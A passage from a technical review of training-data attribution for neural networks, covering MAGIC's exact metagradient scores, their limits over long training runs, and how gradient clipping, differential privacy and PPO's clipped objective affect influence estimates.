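With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 on the image classifier and 0.97 on Gemma. The comparison methods, TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions, reached about 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than chance on Gemma. MAGIC also predicted the size of each change in loss.

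Part of this gap comes from the choice of target. TRAK and EK-FAC estimate an average over runs, while this test evaluates predictions for one particular run. The gap is also large on the classifier trained without Adam, so correcting for the optimizer can't be the main cause there. MAGIC also avoids the other methods' approximations of curvature and of the training path.

Quirke and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment with their own implementation as part of a comparison of four methods, so MAGIC's high LDS doesn't depend on one group's code. With batches of 64, their run took 288 updates.

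### Smoothness

An exact slope is useful only if it stays roughly the same as an example's weight falls from 1 to 0. Suppose the measurement depends on the weight *w* as

$$f(w)=w+0.01\sin(1000w)$$

Removing the example changes *f* by about −1.01, but the slope at *w* = 1 is 6.6, so the predicted change is −6.6. At *w* = 1.002 the slope is −8.9, so the prediction has the wrong sign. These errors occur because the ripple dominates the slope of *f*, even though it changes *f* by at most 0.01.

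Engstrom and colleagues call a training procedure metasmooth if small changes in the example weights cause only small changes in the metagradient. Many standard procedures aren't metasmooth. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that no method that adds up scores for individual examples can predict the effects of removing examples well for these procedures. Engineers can often find a smoother variant, though it may take work. For instance, the ResNet-9 in the MAGIC experiments uses log-sum-exp pooling, a smooth substitute for taking the maximum of several values.

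Ilyas and Engstrom also found a simpler fix, to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point. The scores then leave out the influence of any data used in those first steps.

### Adam's square root

Adam has its own smoothness problem because it divides by $\sqrt v$, whose derivative, $1/(2\sqrt v)$, becomes infinite as *v* approaches zero. A coordinate that has had no gradient so far, such as the embedding of a word that hasn't appeared yet, has a *v* of zero. Adam's update is still well defined there because the usual ε keeps the denominator above zero, but the backward pass can multiply an infinite derivative by a zero gradient. The result is "not a number", which spreads through the rest of the calculation.

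The usual ε doesn't help here because it sits outside the root. MAGIC therefore differentiates a modified Adam with a second constant inside it:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t+\varepsilon_{\text{root}}}+\varepsilon}$$

(The MAGIC paper's formula has the two moments in the wrong places.) With $\varepsilon_{\text{root}}=10^{-6}$, the derivative of the square root can't exceed 500. The constant also smooths Adam's first step, which otherwise depends almost entirely on the gradient's sign and jumps when the sign changes. With the constant, the step is the learning rate times $g/\sqrt{g^2+\varepsilon_{\text{root}}}$, which changes steeply but continuously as $g$ passes through zero.

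This damping changes the training as well as the derivative. A gradient of length 1 spread evenly over 86 million parameters has entries of about 0.0001. If such a gradient stayed constant, ordinary Adam would move each parameter by one learning rate per step. The damped version would move it by about 0.7 learning rates with $\varepsilon_{\text{root}}=10^{-8}$, 0.1 with $10^{-6}$ and 0.01 with $10^{-4}$. Where $\varepsilon_{\text{root}}$ is much larger than $v$, the optimizer is close to SGD with momentum. The scores are exact for this modified optimizer, which may behave quite differently from ordinary Adam.

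Ilyas and Engstrom used 10⁻⁸ for GPT-2 and 10⁻⁶ for Gemma. Quirke and colleagues, who used 10⁻⁶ for GPT-2, call the setting sensitive.

### A full pretraining run

Lee and colleagues tested MAGIC on GPT-2-style models with 86 and 152 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The test consisted of 200 problems in the missing order, such as taking 4, adding 5 and multiplying by 3. The 86-million-parameter model solved 189 of them after 30,518 training steps.

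MAGIC could not score this run. The length of the running metagradient Δ grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step of the backward pass. That is small for one step, but growth of 0.4% over 30,518 steps multiplies a number by

$$1.004^{30518}\approx 10^{53}$$

Of the scores, 44.7% were infinite or undefined, and the largest finite one was 5.5 × 10³⁰. The largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At the growth rate of 0.5% per step, a number that starts at 1 passes this limit after about 17,800 steps. That would leave the earliest 42% of the run without usable scores, which is close to the observed 44.7%.

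64-bit arithmetic would prevent the overflow but wouldn't make the scores useful. Taken literally, a score of 10³⁰ means that removing one block of text would change the loss by 10³⁰, which is impossible. A slope that steep can hold only over a tiny range of weights.

Lee and colleagues also tried clipping Δ, shrinking it whenever it got too long during the backward pass, which leaves the trained model unchanged. On one affected run, clipping reduced the share of unusable scores from 25.3% to zero. But scores computed with clipping had an LDS of 0.217 and 0.168 on two seeds, neither distinguishable from zero.

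Clipping makes the scores finite by changing what they measure. If clipping shrinks all of Δ by one factor, it preserves the ranking of examples within each batch but reduces the scores from earlier steps relative to later ones. A removed subset contains examples from across the run, so its predicted effect depends on the relative sizes of these scores. The low LDS could come from this distortion or from slopes that were already poor predictors, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

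Stronger damping didn't solve the problem either. With $\varepsilon_{\text{root}}$ at 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻², the model solved none of the 200 problems, so there was no skill to attribute. With zero damping, even a short stretch of training gave non-finite scores, while 10⁻⁶ worked for short stretches. Over the full run, no setting Lee and colleagues tried both let the model learn arithmetic and gave stable scores. The model still learned arithmetic after a switch to Muon (194 of 200 solved) or with gradient clipping during training (193), but neither change made full-run attribution stable.

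### Short windows

Lee and colleagues then limited attribution to short windows. Each window starts from a saved checkpoint, trains for a small number of further steps and attributes only those steps. To test the scores, they retrained from the same checkpoint with 1% of the window's text blocks removed. For the 152-million-parameter model they used four windows of 100 steps, with 48 retrained models and eight test questions each:

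| Problems solved at the start (of 200) | Median LDS | Range across questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.991 | 0.980–0.995 |
| 17 | 0.863 | 0.777–0.960 |
| 89 | 0.992 | 0.983–0.996 |
| 174 | 0.991 | 0.985–0.994 |

These predictions are excellent, and the scores worked even before the model could solve any problems. MAGIC differentiates the loss, which changes gradually, while the number of solved problems can stay at zero for a long time.

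The windows are new branches of training, not pieces of the original run. They use text that the run had not yet reached, batches of 512 blocks where the run used 64, and a constant learning rate. All four begin in the first 5% of the run's 91,553 steps. The experiment shows that MAGIC can predict how removing data affects a short continuation of training, but it doesn't show how the data in the original run produced the final model.

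Exact differentiation reached an LDS of 0.84 in an 86-million-parameter window trained with Muon, so it can work for an optimizer that rotates and rescales whole matrices.

Gradient-dot scores for the same blocks had an LDS near zero (0.21 at best), but looked plausible because they marked arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful. Without retraining, one might easily have trusted them. These scores leave out both Adam's scaling and everything after the first step, and the comparison doesn't show which omission matters more. Lee and colleagues had also planned to test SOURCE and TrackStar, but neither produced scores within their compute budget.

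### How long can the horizon be?

For the 86-million-parameter model, with batches of 256 blocks, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps. It fell to 0.28 over 200 steps and −0.08 over 400. Deng and colleagues' experiments left open whether their AdamW scores got worse over longer horizons because gradient products replaced the Hessian. MAGIC doesn't make that substitution and still fails at 400 steps in this model, so a better Hessian alone wouldn't be enough.

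A likely explanation for this failure is that removing 1% of the data moves the parameters far enough to change the gradients and curvature along the training path. The backward pass uses only the original path, so errors build up with each step, as they do for AdamW-influence. Numerical explosion is an unlikely cause because, at the full run's growth rate, 400 steps would multiply the metagradient only about sixfold.

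Batch size complicates the comparison because many windows process a fixed number of blocks, so smaller batches mean more steps. All the 86-million-parameter windows with 512 blocks per batch lasted only 25 steps, and the main ones scored 0.97 to 0.99. A window with 64 blocks per batch scored 0.08, but it would have needed about 200 steps to process the same amount of text. Larger batches don't always help, since at 100 steps a window with 128 blocks per batch scored 0.854 and one with 256 scored 0.570. A run with 512 blocks per batch and 100 steps would help to separate the effects of batch size and number of steps, but it is missing.

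No single number of steps marks the limit in other experiments either:

| Training run | Optimizer | Steps | LDS of exact scores | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style model, fine-tuned on children's stories | AdamW | 256 | 0.995 | *Sketched Metadifferentiation* |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia | Adam | 288 | 0.983 | Quirke and colleagues |
| 86M model, continued pretraining | AdamW | 400 | −0.08 | Lee and colleagues |
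| ResNet-9, from scratch | SGD with momentum | 600 | 0.96 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| ResNet-9, from scratch | SGD with momentum | 2,000 | 0.91 | *Sketched Metadifferentiation* |
| 86M model, full pretraining, clipped scores | AdamW | 30,518 | 0.17–0.22 | Lee and colleagues |

The image classifiers have smooth pooling layers, which may explain why exact scores still worked after 2,000 steps. The fine-tuned language models started from a trained checkpoint, and the one trained on children's stories used a learning rate of only 5 × 10⁻⁶.

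The biosecurity filtering experiment by Quirke and colleagues is further evidence that fine-tuning is easier. They ran MAGIC on LoRA adapters in a 7-billion-parameter model over roughly 1,000 updates, with a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The experiment's success shows that scores can be useful beyond 400 steps, at least at the top of the ranking.

Exact scores can also become less faithful as more data is removed. For the ResNet-9 trained for 2,000 steps, their LDS fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when the share removed rose from 1% to 5%. For the model fine-tuned on stories, it stayed above 0.99 because the learning rate was so low that even the larger removal moves the parameters very little.

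### Rankings from one run do not carry over to another

Lee and colleagues compared four windows that trained on identical blocks and differed only in batch size, optimizer or damping. The rank correlations between their block scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Correlations between runs with different seeds were no higher (0.00 to 0.08), and the top 5% of blocks in those runs overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

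The true effect of a block seems to depend heavily on the run, so an accurate score for one run can be useless for another. Inaccurate scores probably don't explain the low agreement between rankings. If two sets of scores each correlated at 0.84 with the same true effects, they would have to correlate with each other at 0.41 or more. The Muon window had an LDS of 0.84, but its ranking agreed with the others at 0.04 or less.

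This is a serious problem for anyone using exact scores to choose data for a future model. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging scores over many seeds to estimate a block's average effect. If the scores from any two runs correlate at 0.05, an average over 20 runs would correlate at about 0.72 with the average over infinitely many. Each run takes three to five times as much compute as training, so 20 runs would take as much compute as training the model 60 to 100 times to get a single measurement.

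Broader patterns were more stable. The arithmetic data came in four formats: fully worked examples, isolated facts such as 412 + 6 = 418, explanations in words, and code. Lee and colleagues compared each format's share of the most helpful 5% of blocks, and of the most harmful 5%, with its share of the data. Worked examples and isolated facts were overrepresented in both groups across seeds and settings.

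They also deleted each format entirely and trained for eight epochs from the checkpoint at which the model solved 17 problems:

| Deleted format | Problems solved (of 200) | Frequency in helpful 5% | Frequency in harmful 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0 | 2.64 | 2.43 |
| Isolated facts | 126 | 2.14 | 2.16 |
| Code | 139 | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| Explanations in words | 144 | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| Random blocks (control) | 148 | – | – |

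A frequency of 1 means that a format appears as often as expected by chance. Deleting the formats with the most extreme scores did the most damage. But with only four formats, the two rankings would match perfectly by chance once in 24 tries. Worked examples also share the test's format, so the model may have needed them to learn how to write its answers.

Adding up a group's scores, the usual way to predict the effect of deleting it, would have worked badly here. The average score within each format was small and changed sign between windows, because helpful and harmful blocks nearly cancelled. The predicted effect of deleting the worked examples would therefore have been small, but deleting them stopped the model from learning the skill. This isn't a fair test of MAGIC's accuracy, because the deletion lasted much longer than the scored window and the outcome was solved problems instead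 of loss. But it shows that extrapolating from small random removals to removing a whole category can be misleading.

### Many measurements at once

Each MAGIC run scores every training example for one measurement. The average loss on a benchmark is a single measurement, so it needs only one run. Explaining 500 separate predictions would take as much computation as training the model 1,500 to 2,500 times. If the training set has only 2,048 examples, retraining without each example in turn would take about the same compute and give the true effect of removing each one.

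*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* reduces this cost by measuring combinations of predictions. Let *Y* be the table of exact scores, with one row per prediction and one column per training example. By the chain rule,

$$Y=V^\top J$$

where the columns of *V* are the gradients of the predictions at the final parameters, and *J* describes how those parameters respond to the example weights. REPLAY can start from any vector. Starting from *Vz*, a weighted mixture of the prediction gradients, gives $z^\top Y$, the same mixture of the rows.

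Suppose two predictions have the exact scores (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1) for three training examples. One replay of their sum gives *u* = (2, −1, −1). The method estimates each row of scores by projecting it onto *u*, which means finding the closest multiple of *u*. Both estimates are (1, −0.5, −0.5), which has a correlation of 0.87 with each exact row. The projection needs the dot product of *u* with each exact row, but the method hasn't computed those rows. One additional forward pass through training gives the change in the final parameters when the example weights move along *u*. Multiplying this change by each prediction's gradient gives all the dot products.

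The best mixtures depend on the goal. Rows of *Y* can differ greatly in size, and on CIFAR-10 a quarter of the predictions accounted for 99.2% of the table's total squared size. One method, MAGE, chooses mixtures that reproduce the table as closely as possible, so it concentrates on these large rows. LDS counts every prediction equally, so a second method, SPELL, rescales the rows to give small ones the same weight as large ones.

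The table shows the average LDS for 500 predictions with 1% of the data removed:

| Method | Replays | CIFAR-10 | Children's stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Random mixtures | 50 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC, one replay per prediction | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

With a tenth of the replays, SPELL beats the other methods tested with the same budget but gets only a little under 40% of the exact method's LDS. The experiments don't include EK-FAC or SOURCE, which can score many predictions without a separate replay for each, so they don't show whether a small number of exact replays is the best use of the compute. More replays can bring the estimates closer to the exact slopes, but they can't correct the errors that those slopes have over a long run.

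## What does gradient clipping do to a score?

Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient whose length exceeds a set limit, so that one unusual batch can't change the model too much. All clipped gradients have the same length, so a training example in a clipped batch can change only the gradient's direction. Scores that ignore clipping are inaccurate for examples in clipped batches, but no study appears to have measured how much this matters in a real training run.

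### Clipping the whole batch

Engineers usually clip the batch gradient *g*, after averaging over the examples and before the optimizer uses the result. With a limit of *c*,

$$\mathrm{clip}(g)=g\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{c}{\|g\|}\right)$$

where ‖*g*‖ is the length of the gradient across all parameters. Private training instead clips each example's gradient before averaging. The metagradient clipping that Lee and colleagues tried is different again, because it affects only the backward pass.

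Below the limit, clipping does nothing. Above it, the clipped gradient is $c\,\hat g$, where $\hat g=g/\|g\|$ is the direction of the batch gradient. If we remove a small contribution *q* from the batch, the length of *g* falls by about $\hat g\cdot q$, and the clipped gradient changes by

$$\mathrm{clip}(g-q)-\mathrm{clip}(g)\approx-\frac{c}{\|g\|}\Big[q-(\hat g\cdot q)\,\hat g\Big]$$

The bracket contains *q* minus its component along the batch gradient. That component affects only the gradient's length, which clipping resets to *c*. The factor *c*/‖*g*‖ then shrinks what remains of *q*.

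Suppose the batch gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the limit is 1. The clipped gradient is (0.6, 0.8). The table shows what happens when we remove either of two contributions, both of length 0.5:

| Contribution removed | New batch gradient | New clipped gradient | Actual change | Change without clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | (2.7, 3.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) | (−0.3, −0.4) |
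| (−0.4, 0.3) | (3.4, 3.7) | (0.68, 0.74) | (0.08, −0.06) | (0.4, −0.3) |

The first contribution points along the batch gradient, so removing it doesn't change the clipped gradient. The second is perpendicular, and the formula predicts that removing it gives a clipped gradient of (0.68, 0.74), which is correct to two decimals. A plain score treats both removals as changes of length 0.5, which is about five times too large for the second and should be zero for the first.

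Clipping can also change a score's sign. Let the validation gradient be (1, 1) and the example's contribution be (0, 0.5). Their dot product is 0.5, so the example counts as helpful without clipping. Removing the example changes the clipped gradient to (0.65, 0.76) and raises its dot product with the validation gradient from 1.40 to 1.41. The example therefore made an SGD step slightly less useful, because it turned the step away from the validation gradient.

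The corrected one-step scores in a clipped batch always add up to zero, even if the step greatly lowered the validation loss, because the examples' contributions add up to *g*, which has no component perpendicular to itself. Multiplying the plain scores by *c*/‖*g*‖ can instead divide the credit for the step among the examples, as TracIn does. These shares add up to the step's effect on the validation loss to first order, but they don't predict what removing an example would do.

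For a one-step SGD score, the correction needs only one subtraction per step, because subtracting the validation gradient's component along $\hat g$ gives the same dot products as subtracting each example gradient's own component along $\hat g$.

Clipping also changes how an earlier removal carries through later steps. For SGD, the gap between the two runs now follows

$$\delta_{t+1}\approx(I-\eta_tJ_tH_t)\,\delta_t,\qquad J_t=\frac{c}{\|g_t\|}\big(I-\hat g_t\hat g_t^\top\big)$$

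when the limit binds, and *J* is the identity matrix when it doesn't. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2 in every direction, an unclipped step multiplies a gap by 0.8. If the batch gradient is five times the limit, a gap perpendicular to it shrinks only by a factor of 0.96 and a gap along it doesn't shrink at all. In this case, a formula that leaves out clipping underestimates how much of an early example's effect survives.

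### Outliers and the point where the limit starts to bind

The clipping function has a kink at ‖*g*‖ = *c*, where its derivative changes from the identity below the threshold to *J* above it. Removing an example can move the batch gradient's norm across that threshold.

For example, suppose the clipping limit is 1, the batch gradient has length 1.2, and one example supplies 0.5 of that in the same direction. Without that example, the batch gradient has length 0.7 and is not clipped, so the step shrinks from 1 to 0.7 times the learning rate. The derivative with clipping predicts no change and the plain formula predicts a fall of 0.5, but the actual fall is 0.3.

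One outlier can shrink the contributions of every other example in its batch. Suppose nine ordinary examples each contribute (0, 0.1) to the batch gradient and a tenth contributes (12, 0). With a clipping limit of 1, the clipped gradient is about (1.00, 0.07), so the nine ordinary examples together contribute 0.07 instead of the 0.9 they would have contributed without the outlier.

Removing the outlier changes the clipped gradient by about (−1.00, +0.83). The plain formula predicts (−12, 0), which misses the gain for the other nine examples. The derivative with clipping predicts only (−0.01, +0.07), because it measures the effect of slightly reducing the outlier's weight, which would leave the batch gradient far above the limit. Exact differentiation through training would give the same derivative. Correcting the formula for clipping therefore helps with ordinary examples in a clipped batch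 but not with the outlier that caused the clipping.

### Clipping before Adam

Adam computes both of its running averages from the clipped gradient. It cancels any rescaling common to every gradient in the run, but the clipping factor *c*/‖*g*‖ varies from batch to batch. Suppose one batch gradient has a norm twice the limit *c* and another has a norm ten times the limit. Clipping halves each example's contribution in the first batch and divides each contribution in the second by ten. Adam's denominator averages over many batches, so it can't undo this difference. Through the first moment, an example in the first batch counts about five times as much as one with the same gradient in the second.

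Clipping can change how much an example matters even when it scales every gradient by the same factor and leaves the parameters practically identical throughout training. Suppose every batch gradient is (3, 4) and the limit is 1. Adam then takes almost the same steps as it would without clipping. But removing an example's contribution of (0.3, 0.4) from one batch changes nothing in the clipped run, while in the unclipped run it changes both of Adam's running averages and, for a time, the parameters.

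Clipping also limits how long an outlier's effect lasts. In the earlier Adam example, an outlier raised a coordinate's root second moment from 0.01 to 0.033 and shrank later steps for over 1,000 updates. With a clipping limit of 0.1, the outlier could raise the root second moment to only about 0.0105.

The recurrence behind AdamW-influence can include batch clipping. At the example's own step, $J_sq$ replaces *q*. At later steps, $J_tH_t\delta_t$ replaces $H_t\delta_t$, and the clipped gradient replaces $g_t$ in the second-moment terms. Coordinate masks make this harder because the length of *g* and its dot product with each example's gradient depend on all the parameters, so both would have to come from the full gradients during training.

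### Clipping each example's gradient

Differentially private training limits what anyone can learn about a single training record from the finished model. The standard method, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient and adds random noise. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) gives the update as

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta_t}{b}\Big(\sum_{z\in B_t}\mathrm{clip}\big(\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t)\big)+\xi_t\Big)$$

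where $\xi_t$ is Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is proportional to the clipping limit. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, notes that the same modification works for Adam and other optimizers.

With per-example clipping, the batch gradient is still a sum of separate contributions, so removing an example subtracts its clipped gradient regardless of the rest of the batch. For one SGD step, the gradient-dot score therefore uses the clipped gradient in place of the original and needs no projection. With a clipping limit of 1, examples with gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) contribute vectors of length 1 and 0.5, whereas a plain score uses lengths of 5 and 0.5. Later steps are more complicated because changing the parameters also changes the other examples' clipped gradients, each of which needs its own *J*.

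Per-example clipping also changes where training ends. At a minimum of the loss, the average gradient is zero, so clipping the batch gradient has no effect there. The individual gradients generally aren't zero, and clipping them moves the point where they average to zero.

Suppose a model fits a single number *w* to the values 0, 1 and 11, with the loss ½(*w* − *y*)² for each value *y*. Without clipping, training ends at the mean, 4. With a per-example gradient limit of 2 and no noise, it ends at 1.5, where the clipped gradients of 1.5, 0.5 and −2 sum to zero. Removing the 11 then moves the solution to 0.5, a change of −1. The classical influence function uses the unclipped gradient of −9.5 and a curvature of 1, and predicts a change of −9.5/3, or about −3.2. The correct calculation uses the clipped gradient of −2 and an average curvature of 2/3, because the clipped gradient for the 11 stays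 at −2 when *w* changes slightly. It predicts (−2/3)/(2/3) = −1, which matches the actual change exactly.

The noise added in private training doesn't depend on the removed example, so a replay can reuse it and still measure the effect of a removal. A fresh run draws new noise, which tends to hide the effect of any single example. Private training is designed to hide this effect, so average-run tests need many repetitions.

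### What experiments have measured

Some experiments show that per-example clipping changes how much examples matter. Kaiser, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *Laplace Sample Information*, retrained a small image classifier without each of its training examples in turn. They fitted a probability distribution around each set of final parameters and measured how far it moved when an example was missing. For the clipping test they used 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, averaged over five seeds, and varied the limit without adding noise. Lower limits made the examples' effects smaller and more equal. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction for the size of the effects, but the figure and the rest of the discussion agree on this one.)

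This fits the derivation, since a lower limit shortens the longest gradients most. It also suggests that rankings are harder to test under tight clipping, because retraining noise can more easily hide smaller differences between examples. But Kaiser and colleagues measured how much the parameters changed, not whether an example helped or harmed a prediction, and they didn't test whether gradient-based scores could predict the changes.

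Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared training with and without clipping under AdamW. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data, repeating each between one and 50 times, and counted how many the model reproduced when given the preceding text. The clipped runs had a per-example limit of 1 and otherwise used the same settings. Here are some of the results, averaged over three seeds:

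| Model | Repetitions | Reproduced without clipping | Reproduced with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 64.4% | near 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20 | 94.7% | 38.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 88.1% | 40.8% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 50 | 45.8% | about 45% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 61.7% | 83.3% |

Clipping made memorisation much weaker in two models, had little effect in the third and made it stronger in the fourth, Gemma-3-1B. One possible reason for the increase is that Adam cancels any shrinkage common to all batches, so clipping only shifts weight from examples with long gradients to those with short ones. If the planted examples had relatively short gradients in Gemma-3-1B, they would have gained weight. Without data on gradient lengths, this is a guess.

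Kaiser and colleagues saw no effect of noise on the size of the examples' contributions, but Noor and colleagues found that adding noise to clipped training reduced reproduction to zero in all 9,600 tests. The difference could come from the optimizer. Kaiser and colleagues used gradient descent with momentum, whereas under Adam the noise also enlarges the denominator, which shrinks every example's contribution. The noisy models also learned less in general. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on a language inference task fell from 80.7% with clipping alone to 47.4% with added noise.

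Both experiments concern optimizer-dependent influence, and neither tests a score for mismatch.

*IDSISA* (2026), a paper on making models forget training data, attributes poor influence scores to clipping. It compares a simple recurrent network, where clipping was active in about 1.1% of updates, with a BiLSTM, a more stable recurrent network where clipping was active in fewer than 0.1%. The simple network's influence scores had 15 times the variance of the BiLSTM's and took about 256 times as long to compute. But the architectures differ in many other ways, including how stable their curvature is, so the comparison doesn't isolate clipping. The paper also reports 5,355 clipped updates in the simple network's original training and 8,318 when it was retrained from an earlier checkpoint on reduced data. The set of clipped steps can evidently change a lot between a run and its retraining, and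 no derivative along the original run includes that change.

Deng and colleagues come closest to testing how clipping affects a score. They set a maximum gradient norm of 1.0 in their Llama 3.2-1B runs, but their derivation uses the unclipped batch gradient in both of Adam's moments. They didn't measure the resulting error, and their breakdown of error sources covers only a small MNIST network, for which they list no clipping.

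The omission could matter in those runs. The published algorithm combines the moments stored during training, which come from clipped gradients, with the examples' unclipped gradients. If a batch gradient is five times the clipping limit, the first-moment part of each contribution in that batch is at least five times too large. The 50 test examples came from 64 batches, so most comparisons were between examples from different batches, and these errors can change how such examples rank.

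However, clipping is unlikely to explain most of the variation in their Llama results. The clipping limit was the same at every learning rate, but the correlation was much higher at the lowest rate than at the highest. The correlations were lower for Llama than for GPT-2, but the two experiments also differed in task, batch size and mask size.

Lee and colleagues also trained a model with gradient clipping, but they didn't compare the accuracy of attribution scores with and without clipping on otherwise matched short windows.

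### An experiment that would isolate clipping

A small experiment could settle how much error clipping causes:

1. Fine-tune GPT-2 with AdamW from the same starting point and on the same batches, once without clipping and once with a limit that binds in about half the steps. Record the length of every batch gradient.
2. In each run, choose several examples from each of many batches and measure their TSLOO effects.
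3. Score the examples in the clipped run with AdamW-influence in three versions: without clipping, with only the factor *c*/‖*g*‖, and with both the factor and the projection. Also compute the exact derivative, with clipping included in the code that REPLAY differentiates.
4. Compare scores with measured effects, both within batches and across them.

The factor alone rescales every example in a batch equally at its own step, so it should mainly improve comparisons across batches. The projection should improve comparisons within a batch. If the exact derivative is also inaccurate, the likely causes are the kink and other nonlinear effects. The unclipped run shows how accurate the scores are without clipping.

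A low learning rate would keep other errors small, and 48 updates would be enough, as in Deng and colleagues' GPT-2 test. Replaying the run 400 times would take at most 19,200 updates, fewer than one of Lee and colleagues' full pretraining runs. Quirke and colleagues' library already has a deterministic trainer that can set an example's weight to zero without changing the order or composition of the batches.

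## What changes when the training objective itself is clipped?

PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, clips the training objective so that a record stops contributing to the gradient once the policy has moved far enough on it. Removing one record can therefore switch another record's gradient on or off, and a derivative along the original run can't predict this. The main attribution scores for PPO use gradients from before any clipping, so they don't reflect its effects.

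### The clipped objective

A policy assigns a probability to each action *a* in each state *s*. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Each round of training runs the current policy to collect rollouts (records of states, actions and rewards), then makes several passes over them. Each recorded action has an advantage $\hat A$, an estimate of how much better it was than the policy's average in that state.

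After the first update of a round, the policy in training is no longer the one that collected the data. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, measured the difference for each record with the probability ratio

$$r(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the data. Maximising the average of $r\hat A$ makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely, but without a limit the policy can change too much in one round. PPO therefore maximises the average of

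$$L(\theta)=\min\big(r\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range [1 − ε, 1 + ε] with the nearest bound. Here ε is usually about 0.2 and is unrelated to the small constant in Adam.

Suppose a record has an advantage of 1 and a ratio of 1.3. The two terms are 1.3 and 1.2, so the objective is 1.2, and a small change in the policy doesn't alter it. If the ratio is 0.7, the terms are 0.7 and 0.8. The objective is then 0.7, and the record still pushes the policy to make the action more likely. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, work out the gradient case by case:

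| Advantage | Ratio below 1 − ε | Ratio within the bounds | Ratio above 1 + ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | $r\hat A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ | $r\hat A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ | zero |
| Negative | zero | $r\hat A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ | $r\hat A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ |

The gradient is zero only where the policy has already moved far in the direction the record pushes it. Dropping such a record from one SGD update leaves the policy objective's contribution to that update unchanged. The full PPO loss can also include the prediction error of a value function, which estimates future reward, and a bonus for keeping the policy random. PPO doesn't clip these terms, so a record with no policy gradient may still change the parameters through them if the policy and the value function share a network.

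Ratios can move outside the bounds despite clipping. All records share the same parameters, so updates on other records can push a clipped record's ratio further out, and the clipped record contributes no gradient to bring it back. Xie and colleagues cite earlier work in which ratios reached 40.

Adam, which PPO users commonly choose, also keeps moving the policy when every record in a batch is clipped and the gradient is zero, because it uses momentum from earlier updates.

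### How one removal switches another record back on

Suppose a policy has one parameter θ, which starts the round at 0. Record B has an advantage of 1, and the log-probability of its action rises by 1 for each unit of θ, so its ratio is $e^\theta$. After a few updates, θ is 0.191 and B's ratio is 1.21. An earlier update on record A contributed 0.017 of that increase in θ. Without A, θ would be 0.174 and B's ratio would be 1.19.

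The next update uses only B, with plain gradient steps and a learning rate of 0.1. In the actual run, B is above the bound of 1.2, so its gradient is zero and θ stays at 0.191. In the replay without A, B is still below the bound. Its gradient is 1.19, and θ rises by 0.119 to 0.293. Removing A therefore raises θ by 0.102, even though A pushed θ up. A derivative along the original run predicts a fall of 0.017, which has the wrong sign.

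Differentiating exactly through the training code gives the same wrong answer, because the derivative is zero on the flat part of the objective. ReLU units that switch on in one run but not the other cause a similar problem, but here the switching threshold is part of the loss, and many records can approach it in every round.

In a large buffer, the combined effect of these switches is roughly proportional to the shift in the ratios, like an ordinary first-order effect. Suppose a removal lowers every ratio by 0.01, and ten records with positive advantages have ratios between 1.20 and 1.21. All ten would regain their gradients, and with half the shift, about five would. Automatic differentiation still misses this effect because it treats each record separately and finds a slope of zero for every clipped one.

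Clipping holds back whichever run has moved further on a record while the other catches up, so the switches tend to narrow the gap between the runs, although in the example with A and B one large step overshot. A score that leaves out the switches will therefore tend to overstate how much of an early record's effect lasts to the end of the round.

A smoother objective would reduce the problem. Xie and colleagues propose replacing PPO's clipped term with

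$$r\hat A-\frac{|\hat A|}{2\varepsilon}(r-1)^2$$

For a positive advantage of 1, the slope of Xie and colleagues' objective with respect to the ratio *r* is 1 − (*r* − 1)/ε. At ε = 0.2, the slope is 0.05 at a ratio of 1.19 and −0.05 at 1.21. The slope changes by 0.1 between these ratios, whereas PPO's slope drops from 1 to 0 at the bound of 1.2. Beyond the bound, the record also pushes the ratio back toward it. Xie and colleagues designed this objective to control the ratios better, but it should also make influence easier to predict.

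### Scores computed at the start of a round

At the start of a round, the current policy is the one that collected the data, so every ratio is 1. Schulman and colleagues point out that the clipped and unclipped objectives agree to first order there. Each record's policy gradient is $\hat A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, whatever the value of ε, so a score computed from these gradients does not depend on how many records training later clips.

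Suppose two records have the same gradient at the start of a ten-epoch round, but one record's ratio crosses its bound after two epochs. That record contributes to only two epochs while the other contributes to all ten, yet a score computed at the start of the round is the same for both. Such scores probably overrate records with large gradients the most, because those records' own updates move their ratios fastest.

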